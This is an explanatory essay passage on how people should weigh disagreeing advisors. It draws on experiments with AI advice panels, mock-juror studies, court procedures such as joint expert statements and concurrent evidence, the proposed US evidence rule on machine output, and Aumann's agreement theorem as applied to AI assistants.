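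Checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment avoid much of this problem. The buyer's own break-even figure of 50 months is less than five years, which settles that question, interest aside. The homeowner's four reassuring assistants all looked at the same photo, and none of the five assistants could have known from a photo whether the crack was growing. The homeowner could find out by making a pencil mark on each side of the crack and measuring the distance between the marks twice, a month apart.

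## What people do when their advisors disagree

The value of the homeowner's four-to-one count depends partly on how correlated the advisors' errors are. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to study how much weight people actually give such a count.

### The judge-advisor design

Many of these experiments use a set-up called the *judge-advisor system*. A participant, the judge, first answers a question alone. The judge then sees recommendations from one or more advisors and gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

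When a question has two possible answers and the participant disagrees with the advice, either the participant or the advice must be right. Researchers can measure how often people switch to advice that is right and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who does both shows *appropriate reliance*. Both figures are needed because a person who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

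### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba ran this kind of experiment in Japan with 348 online workers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one type: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. They then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%).

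People's final answers were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

How the panel split had a larger effect on what people did. These are the results for panels of three, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

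| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | One dissent | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | One dissent | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | One dissent | 37% | 65% |

On the income task, people relied too heavily on unanimous AI panels, keeping a correct answer only 21% of the time when the panel was wrong. When a single AI dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore recommend that AI panels show minority views.

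But the dissent also halved the rate at which people accepted a correct majority. On income, participants switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. With one dissent, the figures were 46% and 40%. Participants did not distinguish well between good and bad advice in either case, and the dissent mostly made them more stubborn. Their final answers in these cases were no more accurate after a split panel (51% right on income) than after a unanimous one (57%).

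People also seem to give split panels too little weight. If advisors are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, Bayes' rule implies that each dissenter cancels out one member of the majority. A three-to-two majority is then worth as much as a single AI, and a four-to-one majority as much as three AIs that all agree. Participants didn't respond that way:

| Panel | Majority minus dissenters | Switched on income | Switched on reoffending | Switched on dating |
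|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Two to one | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Three to two | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three to none | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Four to one | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five to none | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

The comparison is rough, because these AIs learned from the same data and probably made similar errors, and the cases that divided them may have been harder. Still, it suggests that five AIs added nothing partly because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter, and people heavily discounted divided panels. Final answers were more accurate than first answers on all three tasks after a four-to-one split, but on none after a three-to-two split.

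The advisors in this experiment were decision trees rather than rival chatbots. Decision trees are simple models that sort cases through a series of questions, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation for each prediction. Participants couldn't ask the advisors anything, and they couldn't gain by working out which advisor was best, since all were equally accurate. The results are better evidence of how people weigh brief opinions than of how they handle two long, conflicting answers from assistants they can question.

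### Whether AI panels exert social pressure

The effect of one dissenter resembles a finding from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a participant heard a group of actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the group on about 32% of these trials, but on only 5.5% when they had a single ally.

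Social pressure seems weaker with AI advisors than in Asch's experiment, where participants had to contradict people sitting in the same room. On average, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated the pressure they felt below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Several simply thought the majority was more likely to be right. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone didn't change participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the AIs. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two earlier versions of Asch's experiment that used robots, one in which people conformed to the robots and one in which they didn't.

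Pressure may matter more when a question has no agreed answer. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five chatbots that all took the same side. Groups of chatbots changed people's opinions more than a single chatbot did and made them feel more pressure to agree. Five were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-chatbot group moved away from the chatbots' position. Every group heard the same arguments, so people who heard them from three chatbots had no more evidence than those who heard them from one.

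### When people see a conflict but can't use it

Showing people a second opinion doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who did accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and overall accuracy didn't change. The results were similar whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. The main problem seems to have been that second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right.

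In a third experiment, 336 people worked on the same task, and some could request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one accepted fewer mistakes without rejecting more correct answers, but only when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. The result is promising, though people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't.

People can also ignore a conflict entirely. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people used-car ads and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car from the photos alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

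When those two verdicts agreed, seeing them made people follow correct advice more often (80% of the time instead of 71%) but reject wrong advice less often (25% instead of 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference, and people rejected wrong advice about 46% of the time either way.

It would be unfair to blame participants for ignoring the conflict, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not there was a conflict. Agreement was therefore no sign of accuracy in this experiment, but people treated it as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would use a conflict that does predict errors, as it did in Kohli's panel of nine models. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't find out what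 a conflict meant.

Written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but no better at catching mistakes. Each explanation gave reasons for one verdict, and none explained why the photos and the specifications pointed to different verdicts. Even participants who saw all the verdicts and explanations were right only 67% of the time, while always accepting the overall verdict would have made them right 75% of the time.

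Lee and colleagues tested a situation closer to what a chatbot user sees. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages written by ChatGPT. Some passages correctly said the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. When all the passages a person saw gave the same answer, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different one adopted it. When three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 people (71%) switched to the majority's answer when it was correct, and 11 of 16 (69%) did when it was wrong. Again, people followed right and wrong majorities about equally often.

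People who saw inconsistent passages rated the AI as less capable. One objected, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Inconsistency may also have encouraged closer reading. Average comprehension scores were similar with consistent and inconsistent passages, but after adjusting for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, Lee and colleagues found that inconsistency improved comprehension for people who read two passages and had no clear effect for those who read three. Some people chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent. That is a poor test of a language model's answer, but they weren't allowed to look anything up.

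### Mock jurors and opposing experts

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with mock jurors, who read or listen to an invented trial and give a verdict. The psychologists distinguish *scepticism*, which is lower trust in both good and bad evidence, from *sensitivity*, which is the ability to tell the two apart. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes 12 early studies of expert testimony about the reliability of eyewitnesses. The testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of the studies. Of the eight that also allowed a test of sensitivity, only two found an improvement.

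An expert for the other side seems to have the same effect. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called its own expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. They were no better at telling sound research from flawed when the prosecution expert discussed the research methods. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three further studies in which an ordinary opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the experts.

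*Expert Evidence*, an overview of research from Kovera's laboratory, attributes this scepticism to jurors' assumptions that experts are "hired guns" and that a disagreement between them means scientists haven't reached a consensus. A chatbot user has less reason to suspect a hired gun but can easily make the second assumption, which would be wrong if one assistant had misread a well-established result.

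Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) reported a more encouraging result in *Individual versus group decision making*. They played a recorded trial to 192 students in 32 six-person juries. In the trial, a man claimed that chemicals at work had caused his colon cancer, and each side's expert relied on a study of rats. One study was sound, but the other had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer-reviewed. In every version, the lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weak study.

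The jurors who heard about the flaws favoured the right verdict more strongly, although the average difference was only about one point on a 22-point scale. The effect on the experts' credibility was clearer, especially after the juries had discussed the case. Jurors rated each expert on a six-point scale:

| What jurors heard | Strong expert, before and after discussion | Weak expert, before and after discussion |
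|---|---|---|
| Personal criticism only | 4.6 → 4.8 | 4.9 → 4.4 |
| Personal criticism and the study's flaws | 4.5 → 5.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

This is sensitivity, since trust in the weak expert fell while trust in the strong expert rose. An earlier study from Kovera's laboratory found that cross-examination didn't help jurors spot weak methods. *Individual versus group decision making* offers the possible explanation that jurors in earlier studies of this kind never discussed the case.

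In the experiment, no lawyer criticised the strong expert's study, so jurors could have favoured the right side just by noticing whose research came under attack. That shortcut wouldn't work with two AI assistants, since each will readily criticise the other's answer. The study shows that people can use a valid criticism when somebody provides one, but not that they can tell it from an invalid one.

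Discussion also isn't reliable by itself. When juries heard only personal criticism, members who disliked effortful thinking seemed to become less accurate as they talked. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict.

### Which presentation of a conflict helps

In both literatures, telling people only that their advisors disagree mostly changes how much they trust advice in general. That helps if the advice they would have followed is wrong but hurts if it is right. The used-car experiment suggests that giving people each side's explanation isn't enough either. The best evidence is for pointing out a specific flaw in one side's reasoning that people can understand for themselves, such as a missing control group.

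None of these experiments tested showing users the crux of the conflict, which is the obvious next step for AI advice. Mishra and colleagues recommend explaining the conflict instead of each verdict separately. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging the AIs' reasons so that users can compare them easily, or having the AIs debate before they give advice. They warn that summarising a disagreement too neatly could hide it from the user.

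For the homeowner, the deciding question might be whether the crack is wider at one end. Learning that the assistants differ on this would be more useful than knowing they split four to one, which would only leave the homeowner guessing whom to trust.

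## What courts have learned from opposing experts

Like the homeowner, judges regularly have to decide between experts who contradict each other, often on subjects the judges have never studied. Courts have consulted experts for centuries. In *Using the "Hot Tub"* (Rares, 2017), an Australian federal judge mentions surgeons who told a court in 1345 whether a wound was fresh.

In England, Australia and the United States, each side usually chooses and pays its own experts. George Jessel, a senior English judge, complained about this in 1876. As a barrister, he had worked on a case in which the solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported the client. The court in such a case learns nothing about the other 67.

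That makes the expert's support very weak evidence. Suppose each expert has only a 2% chance of supporting a bad case, and their errors are unrelated. A solicitor willing to consult 68 of them will find a supporter about three times in four.

Jessel concluded that courts should distrust hired experts, but courts could hardly do without them. Learned Hand, later a famous American judge, wrote in 1901 that nobody would deny that the law should use expert knowledge, and that "the only question is as to how it can do so best."

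### Bias in the experts each side hires

Besides being chosen for their views, experts may come to favour whichever side hires them. Real trials can't show whether this happens because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers deliberately look for experts who seem likely to support them. A prosecution expert who rates an offender as dangerous may have tended to give such ratings before being hired.

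In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. The experts scored the offenders on two widely used risk assessments, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

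The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the effect was clearer on the less standardised of the two assessments.

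Experts can also have a stake in a topic before anyone pays them. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, calls people with their own values and preferences about a topic "interested experts". Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists who they would work for in death-penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court. But 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would do the reverse. So some of the bias in real cases probably comes from experts choosing their side.

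Careful methods don't reliably remove the bias. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each one that the defence, the accuser's side or the court had hired them. Half had to fill in a matrix that compared each piece of evidence with several competing explanations. The hiring side made no significant difference to how credible people rated the accusation, but it had a small and only just statistically significant effect on which evidence they chose as most important. The matrix made no difference to either. Two earlier research teams asked people to consider both sides or gave them alternative scenarios, with little or no success.

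### Admissibility tests

A court can refuse to hear an expert whose methods are unreliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check an expert's methods before the expert testifies. Relevant questions include whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results and whether other scientists accept it.

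The test is now set out in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert's evidence to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore made clear that the side offering the expert must first show the judge that the evidence more likely than not meets the requirements.

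This test keeps out some bad evidence, but it can't settle a conflict between two experts who both pass. It would probably not have caught the bias that Murrie and colleagues found, because both groups of experts used the same well-researched assessments. The judge applying the test is usually also a novice in the field, and so faces Goldman's problem before the trial begins.

### Court-appointed experts

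A court can appoint its own experts instead of choosing between those the parties hire. English judges in shipping cases have sat with experienced mariners since the sixteenth century. The mariners advise on questions such as who was at fault in a collision, but the judge decides and may reject their advice.

Jessel thought the court would have great difficulty finding an unbiased expert. Neal's survey suggests one reason. Psychologists who would accept death-penalty work from anyone supported the death penalty somewhat more than those who refused all such work, with average scores of 3.3 and 2.7 on a nine-point scale. A court that appoints an expert in one of these cases can choose only from those willing to do the work, so even an expert working for neither side may not be representative of the profession.

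Relying on a single expert also hides disagreement within the field. Rares quotes another Australian judge, Downes, who objected that the case for using one expert assumes that expert questions have only one answer. A court that hears from one valuer may never learn that half the profession would have used a different method, and a person who consults one AI assistant may miss disagreement in the same way.

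### Joint statements and the Cassimatis case

Courts can also keep both experts and make them work out where they differ. Australian and English courts use a procedure in which the experts first write separate reports, then meet without lawyers and write a *joint statement* that lists what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

In Rares's experience as a barrister, the real dispute between experts was often about their assumptions rather than their conclusions, because each side's lawyers had given their own expert a different account of the facts. Nobody had asked either expert what would follow if the other's assumptions were right. Instead the experts argued about the assumptions, which was mostly pointless, since they had no special knowledge of the events.

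He gives the example of *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)*, a case partly about whether a financial adviser had properly assessed its clients' risk of losing their homes. Two experts disagreed about whether a client's home should count as part of the investment portfolio. When they testified together, it became clear that they were answering different questions. Professor Valentine was asking how risky the client's assets were as a whole, while Mr McMaster was asking how likely the investments were to force the client to sell the home.

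The difference can be large. In an invented example, a family owns a $500,000 home and $200,000 in shares, and the shares lose half their value. The family has lost one-seventh of everything it owns, but half of the investments meant to keep the home safe. Both experts accepted that the home belongs in the first calculation but not the second. Once the judge had identified the two questions, he found that the experts generally agreed on the right analysis.

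After such an agreement, the court still has to decide which question matters or whose account of the facts is true. Those are tasks for a judge, who can do them without becoming an expert in finance.

Joint statements also help when some disagreement remains. Rares describes a dispute over the value of an easement, a right to use someone else's land. The landowner's two valuers valued it at $20 million to $30 million, and the other side's two at about $1 million. The reports from the valuers and experts in several other fields made a stack more than a metre high. Most of the experts outside valuation resolved all their differences in joint statements. The others had one to three small points left each, which the court dealt with in sessions of 10 to 30 minutes. The valuers still had to testify, but they finished in a day and a quarter. Rares estimates that separate cross-examination would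 have taken well over six days.

A supporter chose these cases, and he doesn't say how often joint statements fail. The cases do show that two experts can agree on much of the reasoning and still reach conclusions that differ by a factor of twenty.

### How concurrent evidence works

In a traditional trial, lawyers question each expert alone, and opposing experts may testify days or weeks apart. This tests the expert's composure as well as the evidence. The English barrister Norman Birkett opened a cross-examination about a car fire by asking, "What is the coefficient of the expansion of brass?" The witness couldn't answer and lost his credibility. The expansion of brass depends on its proportions of copper and zinc, so a better expert might have asked Birkett which kind of brass he meant.

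With *concurrent evidence*, nicknamed "hot-tubbing", the experts testify together. Australian courts and tribunals developed the procedure, and one of its first uses in court was in an insurance case in 1985. Rares describes the usual steps:

1. The experts write their own reports, then meet and write a joint statement.
2. After the other witnesses have testified, the experts in one field sit together in court. They share one microphone, so only one can speak at a time.
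3. The judge explains how the session will work.
4. Each expert describes the main issues in their own words. The others may comment and ask questions.
5. The lawyers list the topics on which they want to question the experts, and the court takes these one at a time.
6. On each topic, the experts comment if necessary, and then the lawyers ask questions. A lawyer who gets an unwelcome or confusing answer can immediately ask their own side's expert about it.
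7. The experts may add to each other's answers throughout, and they usually get a chance to explain themselves again at the end.

All the experts therefore answer the same question on the same assumptions, so the judge can compare their answers directly. An expert also has less to gain from evading a question, because another expert sitting alongside can recognize the evasion and point it out.

England adopted a version in 2013, after a pilot in Manchester. *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Jackson, 2016) sets out its rules. The judge leads the questioning and works through an agenda based on the disagreements in the experts' joint statement. At the end of each topic, the judge may summarise the experts' positions and ask them to confirm or correct the summary, so that a judge who has misunderstood the dispute can find out before deciding it.

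Concurrent evidence works best when everyone accepts that the experts are honest and know their field. David Waksman, the judge who ran the Manchester trial, reported that traditional cross-examination was still necessary when one side seriously challenged an expert's competence, independence or credibility.

### How strong the evidence for it is

Most judges who have used concurrent evidence like it. Rares discusses critics who worry that the more confident expert will win regardless of the merits, or that the judge will be left with two opposing opinions that are equally convincing. He replies that these fears haven't come true in practice, but admits that few experts would want to explain in public why they had felt outclassed.

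The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, surveyed people with experience of the procedure for *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2016). These are the shares who thought it did better than other ways of hearing experts:

| Aim | Judges (6) | Lawyers (32) | Experts (51) |
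|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time at the hearing | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Saving the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 59% |
| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |

The judges' percentages are based on six people, so "83%" means five of them. Only four of the lawyers had seen the procedure in a court in England or Wales, and most knew it from arbitration, where the parties hire a private decision-maker. The experts were the least enthusiastic about the quality of the evidence. They split almost evenly on whether the procedure made experts more neutral, with 22 saying yes and 21 saying no.

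Many experts also reported unequal treatment. Of 49 who answered, 19 said the judge hadn't asked them exactly the same questions as the opposing expert, and 30 said the judge hadn't alternated who answered first. Some of this is harmless, since a question may fall within only one expert's field. But one medical expert had to testify ahead of two opponents and could reply to them only by interrupting. Another said the session was almost a case of "he who dominates wins".

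A subtler problem is that experts may only appear to agree. They may sign a joint statement that seems to settle a point on which they still differ, or seem to agree in court when closer questioning would have shown that they don't. Unlike in false agreement, the experts don't really share a view. One lawyer in the survey described a judge who refused to allow questions on issues that the judge thought the joint statement had settled. Another had seen an expert defer to a more senior colleague. A third thought the procedure tends to produce a middle ground, which is no more likely to be right than $44 was for the restaurant bill. The survey didn't measure how often experts only appear to agree.

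None of these figures measure whether courts reach more correct decisions. *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* (Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, 2018) reviewed the evidence for the procedure in the UK and called it "largely anecdotal and impressionistic". Much of it came from specialist courts, where the judge already knows something about the experts' field. Edmond and his colleagues accept that concurrent evidence can work well in skilled hands, but doubt that enough is known to justify extending it to ordinary civil courts. That caution seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a chatbot user, who has neither a judge's training nor several days to read the reports.

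The best test of whether the procedure makes experts less biased had a discouraging result. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluate whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. They classified participants by whether their existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, and randomly assigned them to give traditional testimony, give concurrent testimony or serve as a court-appointed expert. Those in the concurrent group wrote a joint statement before testifying.

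The two sides' ratings of the defendant's responsibility ended up 1.87 standard deviations apart. This means that about nine times in ten, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the defendant as more responsible than a randomly chosen defence expert would. The gap didn't shrink as the case went on, and concurrent testimony didn't reduce it.

Because the researchers grouped people by their attitudes, the gap reflects those attitudes as well as any effect of working for one side. Only 48 of the 93 participants stayed to the end, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The experiment still counts against Rares's view that experts who confer and write joint statements put their loyalties aside.

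The result is compatible with *Cassimatis*, where neither expert had to become less partisan for the judge to see that they were answering different questions. On current evidence, concurrent testimony is better at showing where experts differ than at making them impartial.

### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

Courts have also begun to consider what to do when the expert opinion comes from a machine. Rule 702 applies when a human expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. It is less clear that the rule applies when a party offers the AI's output directly, or through a witness who only ran the software. Furman, who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who doesn't know how the system works.

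In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same reliability requirements as a human expert's opinion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, which were divided.

Supporters of the rule included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often functions like expert testimony. According to Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the US Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence and the proposal addressed a speculative future need. One witness had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an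 expert, and found none (US Courts, 2026). Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that AI evidence without experts was already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts may be right, since AI evidence includes older tools such as facial recognition, and many rulings never appear in published case law.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised the draft. Under the revision, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The court could rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary,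 according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Human experts are using AI to prepare their evidence. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write his report. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, November 2026) reported that a British judge had told experts to be open about such use, as the Civil Justice Council had recommended. Disclosure also matters for joint statements, because if both experts consulted the same model, their agreement on a point may not reflect two independent opinions.

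### Which lessons carry over to AI advisors

Jessel's complaint applies to AI advisors too, because someone who wants a particular answer can keep asking until an assistant gives it. If a model would advise against paying the mortgage fee 90% of the time, a home buyer who asks ten times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one yes. The buyer should count every answer, including the unwelcome ones, and be wary of anyone else who presents a single favourable reply.

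The experiment by Murrie and colleagues gives another reason to ask both assistants the same neutral question. A user who tells one "I'm selling this house" and the other "I'm buying it" has in effect hired them for opposite sides, and a joint statement won't reliably remove a bias they started with.

Some court rules for experts make sense for any advisor. A code of conduct shared by Australian superior courts requires experts to state the facts and assumptions behind each opinion. They must also identify questions outside their expertise and say if an opinion is provisional because there isn't enough data. Experts write their own reports before they confer, which keeps one from adopting the other's view. Two AI assistants should likewise answer separately before either sees the other's answer.

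Unlike a judge, a user can also rerun a discussion between assistants in fresh conversations with the speaking order reversed. If the outcome changes, it depended on the order. To check whether the assistants really agree, the user can ask each one separately to state the agreed point in its own words and say what follows from it.

Other parts of the system depend on the experts being people. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, while an assistant faces no penalty for a false answer. Rares trusts experts to take their duties seriously because they value their reputations. A developer also has a reputation to protect, but a single answer to a homeowner about a wall hardly affects it.

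Cross-examination carries over least well to AI advisors. Furman's committee noted that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". A user can question a chatbot, but cross-examination works partly because human experts resist conceding points. When an engineer admits something that hurts the case of the client who is paying, the admission is informative because the engineer risks losing future work by making it. An assistant loses nothing by conceding, so its concessions are less informative.

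Under Waksman's exception, judges go back to traditional cross-examination when an expert's competence is seriously in doubt, as an AI advisor's often is. The homeowner may not know whether either assistant can judge a crack from a photo. Testing both on cases with known answers would be a better substitute for cross-examination than asking either one whether it is sure.

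## Which disagreements can be resolved, and by what question

In *Cassimatis*, the two finance experts largely agreed once the judge had separated the questions they were answering, but other disputes go on for years. A theorem about probability helps explain the difference by giving conditions under which no disagreement can last. If two advisors still disagree, at least one of those conditions has failed, and the question to ask depends on which one.

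### Aumann's theorem

A *prior* is the set of credences someone has before seeing any evidence. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. This is true even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

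Suppose two people are given a bent coin and think every possible bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will land heads are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, the number alone doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it, because three heads and a tail also give a credence of 2/3. Aumann's result implies that if the two keep announcing their revised credences, they will still end up with the same one.

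A lasting disagreement can therefore have three sources:

- **Different priors.** The parties can then draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake. It helps to ask what each of them took for granted at the start.
- **Unshared evidence.** If their credences aren't yet common knowledge, each may still have something to learn from the other. It helps to ask what one has seen that the other hasn't.
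- **Faulty reasoning.** The theorem assumes that both parties update their credences correctly and report them honestly. If one of them doesn't, someone has to check the steps.

Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree strongly. He thought this might be because they suspect each other of systematic biases, which would put such disputes in the third group.

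Permissivists think that reasonable people can have different priors, while the economist John Harsanyi sided with the uniqueness thesis, which denies this. Aaronson challenges the permissivists in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Whatever made two people's priors differ, such as a teacher or a career, they presumably had the same prior beforehand, so they really differ in experience. For two AI models, the obvious cause of different priors is training on different data by different methods. Part of that difference is evidence that only one model has, but a user can't separate it from the rest.

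### How exchanging credences leads to agreement

Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann's paper, someone draws a card numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's.

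Now Bob says "one third". Alice learns nothing new from this, and she repeats "one half". But if the card had been the 3, she would have learned from Bob's answer that it wasn't the 4, and she would have dropped to zero. Since she stayed at one half, Bob can rule out the 3, and he moves to one half too.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that this process always ends in agreement if the parties share a prior and each could have learned only finitely many things. It also showed that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which both parties repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round and then agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that any finite exchange of credences could come from two perfectly rational people, unless one claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So a user who watches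 one assistant repeat 0.3 and another repeat 0.8 can't tell from the numbers alone that either is being unreasonable.

Aaronson proved that two people can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging at most roughly 1/(δε²) short messages. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, that is about 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. This is far more than an ordinary conversation contains, but the number doesn't grow with how much the two people know. The result was nearly the opposite of what Aaronson had expected, which was that the length of the conversation would explain why honest people go on disagreeing.

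Real people and AI models don't share a prior or update perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a kind of calibration that software can enforce. Over many cases, when the model gives a probability of 0.7 right after the person gives 0.4, the claim should turn out true 70% of the time, and the same goes for every other pair of numbers. If both parties meet this condition, their predictions come within ε of each other in all but a share δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and their final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones. However, both have to learn the outcome after each case, so the method might suit a hospital that uses the same model every day, but not a home buyer choosing a single mortgage.

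### Agreement without the truth

Two parties can agree completely and still leave most of what they know unused. In an example adapted from *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Alice sees the result of one fair coin toss, Bob sees the result of another, and the claim is that the coins match. Both have a credence of 0.5, so they agree at once and would go on agreeing forever, but they would know the answer for certain if they told each other what they saw. The paper gives protocols that avoid this problem under a condition the coins don't meet, which is roughly that whenever the combined evidence helps, at least one party's own evidence helps a little.

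Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis thought such cases were rare, because an exact credence usually reveals the evidence behind it. That reason is weaker when an assistant rounds its answer to "about 70%". In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues also construct cases in which the parties immediately agree on a bad choice. In other cases they construct, reaching a lasting agreement takes far more communication than sharing all the evidence.

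Exchanging only verdicts is worse still. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a puzzle in which two agents hold three pieces of evidence between them. If they exchange exact probabilities, each message passes on one more piece. If they exchange only the action they prefer, every message repeats the first piece, and their choice differs from the best one a quarter of the time. But when the researchers had language models solve mazes that each model could see only part of, the probabilities they stated were often no more useful than bare recommendations. They became useful after the researchers corrected them for miscalibration.

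*TRACE* (2026) points out that applying Aumann's theorem to language models is a modelling assumption, and that the process converges whether or not the claim is true. A user who lets two assistants talk until they agree may therefore end up with a shared mistake. It is better to find out what they disagree about and check that.

### Cruxes and the double crux method

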